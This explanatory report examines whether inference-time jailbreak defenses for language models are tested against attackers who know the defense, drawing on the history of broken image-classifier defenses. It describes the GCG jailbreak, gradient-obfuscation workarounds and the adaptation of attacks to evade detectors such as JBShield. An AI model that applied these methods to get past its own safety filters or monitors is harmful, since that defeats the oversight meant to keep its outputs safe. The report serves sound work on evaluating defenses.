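# Are inference-time safety defenses tested against attackers who know the defense?

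## How a language model writes an answer and where a defense can step in

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, but people keep finding wordings that get around the training. Many developers therefore add safeguards that act while the model is in use. These are called inference-time defenses, because running a trained model is known as "inference". Some screen the request or the completed reply. Others act as the model writes, by discarding risky continuations, making a refusal more likely, or stopping a reply partway and removing part of it.

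Papers that propose such defenses often report that attacks which used to work now nearly always fail. The strength of this evidence depends on the attacker, especially on whether the attacker knew about the defense. Research on image classifiers had the same problem years earlier, when many published defenses failed against attacks designed specifically to beat them.

### From scores to words

A language model takes in text and returns a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The decoding procedure then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until an end marker or a length limit stops the loop.

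Four tokens are enough to show how this works, although real vocabularies have tens of thousands. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Our example assigns those logits, in order, to the tokens *Sure*, *Sorry*, *here* and *but*, and the text so far is a request the model ought to refuse. To find the probability of *Sure*, we raise *e* to the power 1.2, which gives 3.32, and divide by 7.49, the sum of the exponentials for all four tokens. The result is .44.

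| Token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.1 | At temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sure* | 1.2 | .44 | .59 | .95 | .27 |
| *Sorry* | 0.9 | .33 | .32 | .05 | .26 |
| *here* | 0.1 | .15 | .07 | 0 | .24 |
| *but* | −0.5 | .08 | .02 | 0 | .23 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, in this case *Sure*, so the same prompt gets the same answer every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that people don't use greedy decoding with large models in practice, because the text is generic and often repetitive.

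The usual choice is sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks *Sure* 44 times in 100 and *Sorry* 33 times. Before applying softmax, the program divides every logit by a setting called temperature. A low temperature shifts probability toward the greedy choice, and a high one makes the probabilities more even, as the right-hand columns show. Sampling matters for safety because a model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. If *Sure* always led to a harmful answer, five independent tries would produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.56⁵, or about 94 percent, even though the chance on each try is only 44 percent.

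Beam search keeps several candidate texts instead of committing to one token at each step. It extends each candidate by every possible token, multiplies the probabilities and keeps the few highest-scoring texts. With room for two candidates, the first step keeps *Sure* and *Sorry*. Suppose the model then gives *here* a probability of .45 and *but* a probability of .30 after *Sure*, and gives *but* a probability of .80 after *Sorry*. "Sorry but" scores .33 × .80 = .26, "Sure here" scores .44 × .45 = .20, and everything else scores lower, so beam search would return "Sorry but". Greedy decoding on the same model would have written "Sure here". The second-step numbers are invented for illustration, and beam search doesn't generally favor refusals. But whether a model complies can depend on the decoding method, which is not part of its training and which a developer can rewrite in an afternoon.

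### Jailbreaks, judges and what the attacker can see

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it should refuse. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe jailbreaking as an optimization problem in *SoK*, a survey of safeguards against jailbreaks. The attacker submits a prompt, the model returns a response, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether the response meets a given harmful objective. The attacker wants the prompt most likely to get a "yes" from the judge. If a safeguard is in place, the attack has to get past it and still obtain a harmful response, so a prompt that passes a filter but produces a harmless response is a failure.

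Researchers summarize such trials as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, point out that some papers average over repeated tries, some count a request as broken if any try succeeds, and some count it if any one of several versions of the attack succeeds. These counting rules can change the ASR a lot. As a baseline, Luo and Han sent plainly worded harmful requests, with no attack, to Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, sampling at temperature 1 and counting any success. The ASR rose from 58 percent with 5 tries per request to 83 percent with 15, 94 percent with 36, and 98 percent with 80. On GPT-4o it rose only from 7 percent to 11 percent, so repeated tries help mainly against a model that already refuses unreliably.

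The judge is another source of error. Early judges looked for keywords and often made mistakes. Language models now do most of the judging, but they also produce false alarms and misses. Luo and Han conclude from earlier work that no judging method, including majority voting, is clearly the best at matching human judgments.

Together, these choices can make the same attack appear to always fail or always succeed. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an automated attack from 2023 that searches for a string of characters to append to a request. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 0 percent for GCG on Vicuna, while Luo and Han report 100 percent. The two teams used different requests and different judges, and Luo and Han allowed 15 tries per request. With that many tries, plain requests with no appended string succeeded 83 percent of the time. Finding out which difference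 mattered most would take a further experiment. Someone who read only one of the papers would badly misjudge how vulnerable Vicuna is.

A low ASR is also easy to achieve if nothing else counts, because a system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. The second measure is therefore the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defended system turns down. Wang and colleagues call it the false positive rate. Researchers often measure it on sets such as XSTest, which contain innocent questions that sound alarming, like "how do I kill weeds?"

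Attackers differ in what they can see. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system. For a language model, that includes the weights, which let the attacker compute gradients that show how a small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send queries, but some services return probabilities along with the text, which reveals more than the text alone. The taxonomy lists hiding these probabilities, and settings like temperature, as measures an operator can take, though honest users lose access to them too.

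Access to the model and knowledge of the defense are separate, though the labels tend to combine them. NIST's white-box attacker has both. But a person with only a chat window may well have read the paper that describes the defense, while a researcher with all the weights may run an old published attack without adapting it to the defense. In that case, the person with the chat window may test the defense harder despite having less access.

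### Five places to step in

When a request arrives, a defense can block the prompt, rewrite it or add to it. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), for example, places a written risk assessment before the user's words. This needs no access to the model's internals, so a company can do it with a model it rents from someone else. However, the defense has only the request to work with. GCG strings are gibberish and easy to spot. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), about 90 percent of them score above 1,000 on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. But the same paper describes jailbreaks in fluent prose, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, that have ordinary perplexity and contain no suspicious string for a filter to remove.

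The model then processes the prompt, and a defense can inspect its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Mia and colleagues run the prompt through the model once, take the activations at the last token in a chosen layer, and feed them to a small classifier that determines whether the model should begin an answer.

The model then chooses each token. A defense can step in here by changing the probabilities before the draw or by removing some candidates. This is attractive because an attack can make a refusal less likely without ruling it out. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined Vicuna's first-token probabilities under a GCG attack. *Sure* dominated, but *Sorry*, *I* and *As*, the usual openings of a refusal, were still among the leading candidates. In the toy vocabulary, moving 0.06 of probability from *Sure* to *Sorry* is enough to make greedy decoding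 choose *Sorry*.

While the model is writing, a defense can check the text so far and either stop or go back and try again. Once the answer is complete, a second model can read all of it and withhold it. This final check has the most evidence, but the user has to wait until the full response is written.

The rest of this report is mainly about defenses that act on the token choice or on the partial answer, which it calls "decoding-level" defenses. The literature has no settled name for them. Luo and Han put the steering of decoding under "inference", while Mia and colleagues group safe decoding with checks on finished output. What a defense does is therefore a safer guide than the category its paper puts it in. Luo and Han tested 15 defenses, all of which act on the prompt or on the finished answer, so their results are not evidence about whether decoding-level defenses work.

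Developers like these defenses partly because changing how a model decodes leaves its weights alone, while retraining a large model is expensive and slow. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that safety policies and attacks change after a model's release. Some of these defenses need no retraining, but SafeDecoding fine-tunes a second copy of the model on refusals and uses it while generating the answer.

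The better reason is that the defense can use the answer as well as the question. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of several models at the end of a jailbreak prompt with those during the reply. They mapped where harmless and malicious instructions lie in the space of activations and found that the jailbreak prompts often fell among the harmless ones. As the model wrote its reply, the activations drifted toward the malicious region, presumably because a reply that explains how to do something harmful eventually has to become specific. Vicuna-7B's activations drifted almost at once, whereas Llama-2-7B's stayed on the harmless side for more than 37 tokens, or a sentence or two. These results are averages over jailbreaks from a stored collection, so they describe how activations drift when the attacker has made no effort to prevent it.

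Defending a model during decoding has limits. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a rival approach, objects that a decoding-time defense takes its signal from the behavior of the model under attack, so whatever misleads the model may mislead the defense as well. The objection is fair, but it applies less to a separate model that checks the partial text than to a score computed from the attacked model's own activations. A decoding-time defense also requires control over decoding. The survey counts decoding among the methods that suit models available only through an outside company's interface, which seems generous, since altering token probabilities requires access to the logits. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them with plain sampling and leave the defense out. A decoding-time defense therefore protects a service, and a white-box attacker in this setting is someone who knows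 the weights but still has to get a prompt past the operator's defended copy.

### Ninety-eight out of a hundred

Suppose a team builds a defense of this kind and collects 100 jailbreak prompts that other people wrote before the defense existed. All 100 work on the model without the defense, but only 2 work with it. Assume that the judge made no mistakes and that the system still answers harmless questions. The ASR has fallen from 100 percent to 2 percent.

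That result is valid for a certain population of prompts. If future attackers draw from the same population, the true rate is below about 7 percent, allowing for sampling error. An operator whose users mostly copy jailbreaks from internet forums therefore has good reason to install the defense.

An attacker who has read the team's paper has no reason to draw prompts from the pool. They know what the defense checks and when, so they can write prompts with that check in mind and keep trying until one works. Wang and colleagues define the attacker's success as a maximum over all possible prompts, but the team measured an average over 100 prompts fixed in advance. An average of 2 percent is consistent with some prompt succeeding every time, and equally consistent with there being no such prompt that anyone could find. Testing another 900 prompts from the same pool would reduce the sampling error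 but wouldn't show which is true.

A static evaluation tests a defense on a fixed set of prompts. The only way to learn how the defense handles other prompts is to attack it in earnest with an attack designed for it, called an adaptive attack. Past research gives some reason to expect that defenses will do worse under such attacks. Vassilev and colleagues write that research on defending classifiers against manipulated inputs has "a history of publishing defenses evaluated under relatively weak adversarial models", and that stronger attacks later broke those defenses.

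## Obfuscated gradients and the image-classifier defenses that failed

Most of that history concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixels and return a probability for each label on a fixed list. Around 2013 researchers noticed that changes too small for a person to see could make a network mislabel a picture. They called a picture changed this way an adversarial example. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016) changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel and made a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes return any label they chose (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*).

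Many teams proposed defenses and mostly tested them on the same three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color pictures of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

### The attacker's maximization problem

A team defending a classifier first sets a perturbation budget, the set of changes an attacker may make. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. Other budgets limit the number of altered pixels or the total Euclidean distance. A picture of a frog changed this little still shows a frog, so any other label is an error and nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded.

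Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a maximization. For a picture *x* with correct label *y*, and a network with weights θ, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximize *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) over all δ in *S*.

The loss *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is. A defense is good only if the loss stays low at the worst δ in the set.

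The standard way to search for that δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the network more wrong. Every pixel then moves a small distance α in its direction, and any pixel that has left the budget goes back to the nearest allowed value (the "projection", written Π):

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sgn ∇*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)).

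The attacker repeats this, often 20 to 100 times. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, uses the whole budget in one step.

PGD could get stuck on a low peak of the loss and miss a higher one. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of pictures and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended far apart, but at peaks of almost equal height. The team conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they conceded that a few isolated higher peaks might exist. If they are right, a failed PGD attack is decent evidence that a picture is safe, as long as the gradient correctly shows which changes to the picture raise the loss.

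### Distillation, or a defense made of rounding error

Defensive distillation was an early defense whose gradient was useless to attackers. Its designers trained a network with the softmax temperature set to 100, recorded the probabilities it gave for the training images, and trained a second network with the same architecture to reproduce them, again at temperature 100. They then ran the second network at temperature 1. The success rate of a leading attack fell from about 95 percent to 0.5 percent. A follow-up paper, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

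The attack failed because of numerical rounding. Training divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger, and at temperature 1 they stay that large. If the logits of the two leading labels would normally be 3 apart, they are now 300 apart, and the runner-up has a probability of about *e*⁻³⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹³⁰. The 32-bit numbers that these programs use can't represent anything below roughly 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so it doesn't show the attack how to change the image.

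In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by 100 before taking the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. Its success rate on MNIST rose from 0.45 percent to 96.4 percent, and it altered 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same modified attack succeeded 86 percent of the time and had to alter more pixels. They admit this comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it leaves little reason to think that distillation helped.

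Their longer paper introduced new attacks that succeeded on every picture, whether or not the network was distilled. It also undercut what had looked like the best evidence for the defense. The old attack's success rate had fallen as the temperature rose, from 91 percent at temperature 1 to 24 percent at 5 and 0.5 percent at 100. With the new attack, Carlini and Wagner found no relation between the temperature and how much they had to change a picture (a correlation of −0.05), so raising the temperature had only made the old attack fail more often. They could not explain why dividing the logits did not make the fast gradient sign method work.

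### Ten detectors

Other teams tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods against three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has no copy of the detector itself.

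Several detectors did badly even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because their designers had tested them on weak attacks. One had caught 99 percent of simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested it against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, and the best version they could train caught 81 percent and wrongly flagged 28 percent of ordinary pictures.

Other defenses held up until the attacker took them into account. One design adds an extra label, "adversarial", and trains the network to use it. On MNIST it caught 98.5 percent of adversarial examples made for the unprotected network. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the protected network directly, searching for examples that also avoided the extra label. They succeeded every time, with changes about 10 percent larger than those needed to fool the unprotected network. Keeping the parameters secret didn't help much.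 Attackers who trained their own copy on different data fooled the defender's version 98 percent of the time.

Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, one based on dropout was the hardest to beat and the only one they said they had not completely broken. Dropout switches off random parts of a network. The detector runs a picture through the network 30 times with different parts switched off and rejects the picture if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first added this measure of variation to their attack's objective, as they had with other detectors, but the detector still caught 60 percent of the attacks. They could have reported that the defense survived an attacker with perfect knowledge, but they looked for the reason and found that gradient descent handled their objective badly because its values varied over such a wide range. They replaced it with the average loss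 over several fixed random versions of the network, and the new attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the pictures had to be about five times larger than without the defense, but they were still invisible.

Tailored attacks defeated all ten defenses. Five gave no extra robustness against them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. The MNIST results could be especially misleading. One detector worked on MNIST because images of real digits have blank borders, while adversarial examples usually had faint marks there. An attacker can leave the border unmarked, and CIFAR-10 images have no blank border.

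### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

By 2018 most teams knew that they should test against iterative attacks like PGD, and many reported that their defenses survived. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defense made its gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still existed. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, staying within the threat model that each paper had set. (One of the seven described a way to characterize adversarial examples, which its designers did not intend as a defense.)

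**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose a defense rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classification. A pixel at 0.60 rounds to 0.50. If the attacker nudges it to 0.61, it still rounds to 0.50, so the loss doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD will leave the pixel at 0.60 however many steps it takes.

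An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture through the real defense, rounding included, but computes the gradient as if rounding were a smooth function that resembles it. Here the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is the obvious substitute because a rounded pixel is close to the original. The slope of 2*z*² at *z* = 0.50 is 2, which is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel in steps of 0.01, to 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63. The last value is within the budget of 0.031 and past the halfway point of 0.625, so it rounds to 0.75, and the loss jumps from 0.50 to 1.125.

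| Pixel | After rounding | Loss | True gradient | Gradient with the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0 | 3 |

A pixel at 0.55 could not have reached the halfway point, so rounding does neutralize some pixels. If the values are evenly spread, about a quarter of them are close enough to a boundary to cross it. That is about 760 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and each one that crosses moves by 0.25 instead of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues beat a real defense of this type, which reduced the number of color levels in ImageNet photographs, by using the identity function as the stand-in. They stress that the stand-in should be used only to calculate the gradient. When they also used it in place of the defense in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed,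 because it then targeted a different system.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that make random choices at test time. One of the nine resized each picture by a random amount and padded it with a random border. A gradient computed for one draw may point the wrong way for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), came from work on physical objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted an object that would fool a classifier from any angle. At each step they drew random viewpoints and lighting conditions, computed a gradient for each and followed the average. This is valid because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

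∇ E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = E[∇*f*(*t*(*x*))],

where *t* is a random transformation and E is the average over draws. They 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting pattern, and the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

The designers of the resizing defense had attacked it with a small set of fixed random patterns, which reduced its accuracy to 32.8 percent. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew new patterns at every step and reduced the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all ten random draws. Another of the nine defenses switched off random neurons. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks, and averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to zero as well.

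**Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defense runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in. The gradient of the whole chain is a long product of factors, which tends to shrink toward zero or grow very large. Defense-GAN, for example, has a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers *z* into a picture of a digit. The defense searches for the generated picture closest to the input and classifies that one instead. An attacker can avoid differentiating through this search by searching over *z* instead of over pixels, a technique called reparameterization. Every candidate is then a picture that the generator can produce, and a perfect version of the defense would pass it through unchanged.

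This attack worked every time against an idealized Defense-GAN. It failed against the real one, whose imperfect search changes even images it should leave alone. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then used BPDA and succeeded 45 percent of the time, so Defense-GAN is the one defense they broke only partly. It is an open question whether the other 55 percent of attempts failed because the defense is robust or because the attack was too weak, since either would produce the same result.

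For each of several defenses, the table compares the accuracy under attack that its designers reported with its accuracy under the 2018 attacks. The attack budgets differ between rows.

| Defense | Pictures | Designers' figure | After the 2018 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (pixels become strings of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
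| Compression, patching and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the picture) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

### Warning signs

Readers can often suspect obfuscated gradients from a paper's own results, because the numbers contradict each other. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs:

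- A one-step attack beats an iterative one, although the iterative attack can do everything the one-step attack does and then continue.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- With no budget at all, the attack still fails on some pictures. It should never fail, since the attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class.

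Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the black-box sign before anyone broke it. White-box attacks left it with 80 percent accuracy, while adversarial examples made for a different network lowered its accuracy to 67 percent. Defense-GAN showed the last sign, because an attack with no limit on how much it could change the image fooled its strongest version less than 5 percent of the time. A defense that shows none of the signs could still have obfuscated gradients.

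A good standard attack can also find many weaknesses without being tailored to the defense. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings, one of which uses random search and no gradients, and counted a picture as broken if any of the four succeeded. They ran this package, AutoAttack, on 49 models from recent defense papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but one case, and more than 10 points lower in 13. On one CIFAR-10 model, the three gradient-based attacks left between 32 and 79 percent accuracy, while the random search left 20. On another, an attack that maximized the usual loss left 89 percent, while a similar attack with a different loss left none. A test that isn't adaptive can therefore be informative, but it needs to use varied attacks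 that someone has checked work on this kind of system. Even then it can miss weaknesses in a defense with an unusual design, and Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more published defenses the same year with attacks written for each.

### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training is the exception in the table. At each training step, Mądry and colleagues used PGD to find the worst versions of the training pictures within the budget, then updated the weights to classify those versions correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 percent of unmodified pictures correctly, compared with 95.2 percent after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8 percent under a 20-step PGD attack.

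This figure probably survived for two reasons. The finished network is an ordinary one, with no added rounding, random draws or inner search, so its gradients still describe how it behaves. The training also depended on PGD. If the gradients had been useless, PGD would have found only weak examples and the network would have learned little from them. That happens when the attack used in training is weak. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step method learned to handle its examples but had no resistance to PGD. The thermometer encoding defense also used adversarial training, but the attack it trained against worked poorly on the encoding, and the combination was worse than adversarial training alone.

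Mądry's team also made a modest claim. They reported that their network failed more than half the time, and called this "still far from satisfactory". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not lower the network's accuracy any further, and noted that the team had already run all the checks for obfuscated gradients. Croce and Hein did lower it, but only from 47 percent to 44.

Defenses have improved slowly since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, is 75.3 percent accurate under attack and 93.6 percent accurate on untouched pictures. The best ordinary models reach 99.5 percent on untouched pictures, about six points higher. Larger models and more data help, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent, partly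 because some of the attacked pictures fool people too. The protection also applies mainly to attacks within the budget used in training. Apart from methods that come with a proof, such as randomized smoothing, no other approach to defending image classifiers has a comparable record.

### What carries over to decoding

Choosing a token is a discrete step, like rounding a pixel. In the four-token vocabulary from earlier, *Sure* has a logit of 1.2 and *Sorry* has 0.9. If an attacker's change to the prompt raises the logit of *Sorry* by 0.1 or 0.2, greedy decoding still picks *Sure*. It switches to *Sorry* only when the increase exceeds 0.3. The gradient of the chosen token is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist.

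Decoding-level defenses add more steps that obfuscate gradients. A defense that discards risky beams either keeps or drops each candidate, which shatters the gradient. If a defense samples randomly, the gradient from one run may mislead an attacker on the next. A defense that stops and restarts an answer adds a yes-or-no decision and another pass through the model each time. The decision can shatter the gradient, and the repeated passes can make it vanish or explode.

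PixelDefend is the image defense most similar to inference-time defenses for language models. It uses a generative model to clean up a picture by greedy decoding, choosing likely pixel values much as a language model chooses tokens. Its designers thought an attack on the whole system was impractical because the gradients vanish over such a long computation. BPDA got around this problem and reduced accuracy under attack from 46 percent to 9 percent.

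When a paper reports that a decoding-level defense stops GCG, the attack may have failed even though a prompt that beats the defense exists. GCG as published computes its gradients from the model's token probabilities and ignores any filter applied to them afterward, which makes it a zero-knowledge attacker in Carlini and Wagner's terms. Including the filter in the calculation may not help by itself, since the gradient could then be zero. The remedies used against image-classifier defenses have natural counterparts here, such as replacing a hard keep-or-drop rule with the smooth score behind it, or averaging over many sampled answers.

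Most of the warning signs carry over too. For example, if handwritten jailbreaks work better than a gradient attack that had full access to the defended model, the gradient attack was probably broken. But handwritten jailbreaks also limit the comparison with images, because they use no gradients and so a defense can't stop them by hiding gradients.

### What does not carry over

Text has no equivalent of the 0.031 budget. Most image research limits the attacker to small changes, as *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) points out, while most text research has relied on automatic ways to check the right answer or on small edits that supposedly leave it unchanged. Someone writing a jailbreak has no original prompt to stay close to and can use any words, so a team can't make a claim as exact as "47 percent accuracy within a budget of 0.031", and a tester can't raise the budget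 gradually and watch accuracy fall. The number of queries can serve as a substitute, but it measures effort and doesn't define which prompts are allowed. The sign about unlimited attacks also fails for text. An image attacker with no limit on changes must always succeed, but a system that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, whatever the prompt.

Success is also harder to recognize, because it depends on a fallible judge rather than a known correct label. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, describes the newer problems as less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. It adds that companies keep updating the models behind their services, so other researchers often can't repeat a test on the same system.

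The most serious difference between text and images may be that text lacks a reliable optimizer. An attacker can change a pixel by 0.01 but can't move a token slightly toward another token. The gradient gives only a rough estimate of what a swap would do, so GCG has to try many swaps and measure each one. Text also has no counterpart to the 100,000 restarts that ended at nearly the same loss, so a failed search might have succeeded from another starting point. A tester's failure is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for images, although the same difficulty handicaps real attackers, and a defense that nobody can beat in practice is worth having. Even with a good optimizer and full knowledge of the dropout detector, Carlini and Wagner failed on their first attempt, and they learned that the detector was beatable only by investigating that failure.

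## What counts as a test by an attacker who knows the defense

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the particular defense. The standard advice comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing image classifiers. It tells anyone who has built a defense to ask what attacks could defeat it, and then to show that every plausible one fails. Language-model defenses have mostly faced much weaker tests, because their designers tend to reuse old prompts or run old attacks unchanged, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

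### Four weaker tests

The easiest test is to replay prompts that other people wrote earlier. *Breaking the Assumptions* did this deliberately, using public jailbreaks and an attacker who doesn't know which defense is running. That suited its purpose of finding defenses that fail, since a defense that fails against existing prompts is unlikely to do better against tailored ones. But passing this test is little evidence that a defense would withstand an attacker who knows about it. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a rule-based filter for prompts, is unusually open about this limit. It distinguishes attackers who are unaware of any defense, attackers who know that a filter is active, and attackers who know the exact rule. Its experiments test only the unaware attacker, and it claims no robustness against someone who knows the rule.

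A tester can also use a transfer attack, which is optimized on the undefended model and then sent to the defended one. This is a useful check for obfuscated gradients, because the search never has to compute a gradient through the defense. But for the same reason, the search doesn't optimize for getting past the defense.

Running a published attack such as GCG on the defended system comes closer, but the attack still optimizes its original objective. Suppose a service stops any answer with a risk score above 0.5, and the attack maximizes only the probability that the answer starts with *Sure*. It might raise that probability from 0.44 to 0.99 while the risk score stays at 0.8. The service then stops every answer, and the tester records an ASR of zero. Ten times the compute might raise the probability to 0.999, but the service would still stop every answer. An adaptive attack would include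 the risk score in its objective.

| Test | What the search works on | Fitted to the defense? | Why it might fail on a weak defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed prompts | Nothing | No | Nobody wrote the prompts for this system |
| Transfer attack | The undefended model | No | The search never met the defense |
| Generic attack | The defended system | No | The search had the wrong goal |
| Generic attack, more compute | The defended system, for longer | No | The search still had the wrong goal |
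| Adaptive attack | The defended system | Yes | The tester adapted it badly |

A success is a real break in any row. Only the failures differ in what they are worth.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) shows how a generic attack can be made adaptive. JBShield is a detector that checks a model's activations for two concepts, harmful content and jailbreaking. The attacker had the detector's thresholds and reference data, and changed GCG's objective to account for what the detector measures. Pushing one of the two signals below its threshold was enough to defeat detection.

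### What the defender may keep secret

Giving the attacker that much information follows a rule from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how the system works. Only the key has to stay secret. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a cipher system means new equipment and training for everyone who uses it.

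Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning, even where the attacker can only send queries. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. For example, a defense can keep secret the random numbers it draws anew for each input, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

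A test of a decoding-level defense may therefore keep the random draws that pick each token secret from the attacker, but it must reveal the rule for discarding candidates and the method for detecting a dangerous answer. A threshold is harder to classify because the operator can change it in seconds, but someone who sends enough borderline requests may be able to work out roughly where it lies. Hiding a classifier's parameters may not help much, since an attacker can train a copy, as Carlini and Wagner did with an image detector.

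### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues had built or broken several of the image defenses already described. They begin with the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, no experiment could contradict the claim that a defense works. They also show that random testing reveals little. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure.

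The guidelines reject the zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the defense, as a standard for testing. Carlini and Wagner used this attacker in 2017 to show that some detectors failed even against it. Other teams then cited their paper as a reason not to test against stronger attackers. According to the guidelines, Carlini and Wagner regret not having been more explicit.

Much of the practical advice is about checking the attack, since an attack can fail because of a bug. The tester should remove the protective parts of the defense, leave everything else running and confirm that the attack now works. If the defense is random, the tester should fix the random choices first. An attack that still fails is probably broken. Once it works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness. A team that invents a new attack should try it on defenses that others have already beaten. All of this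 is easy with a decoder, where a tester can, for instance, fix the random seed or let a filter compute its scores without acting on them.

The guidelines end with a long checklist, which Carlini and colleagues call "neither necessary nor sufficient". Adversarial training, the most durable image defense, did not satisfy every item, and a defense that satisfies them all could still be worthless. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still cites the list to justify its choice of attacks.

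### Thirteen defenses, nearly all with adaptive tests

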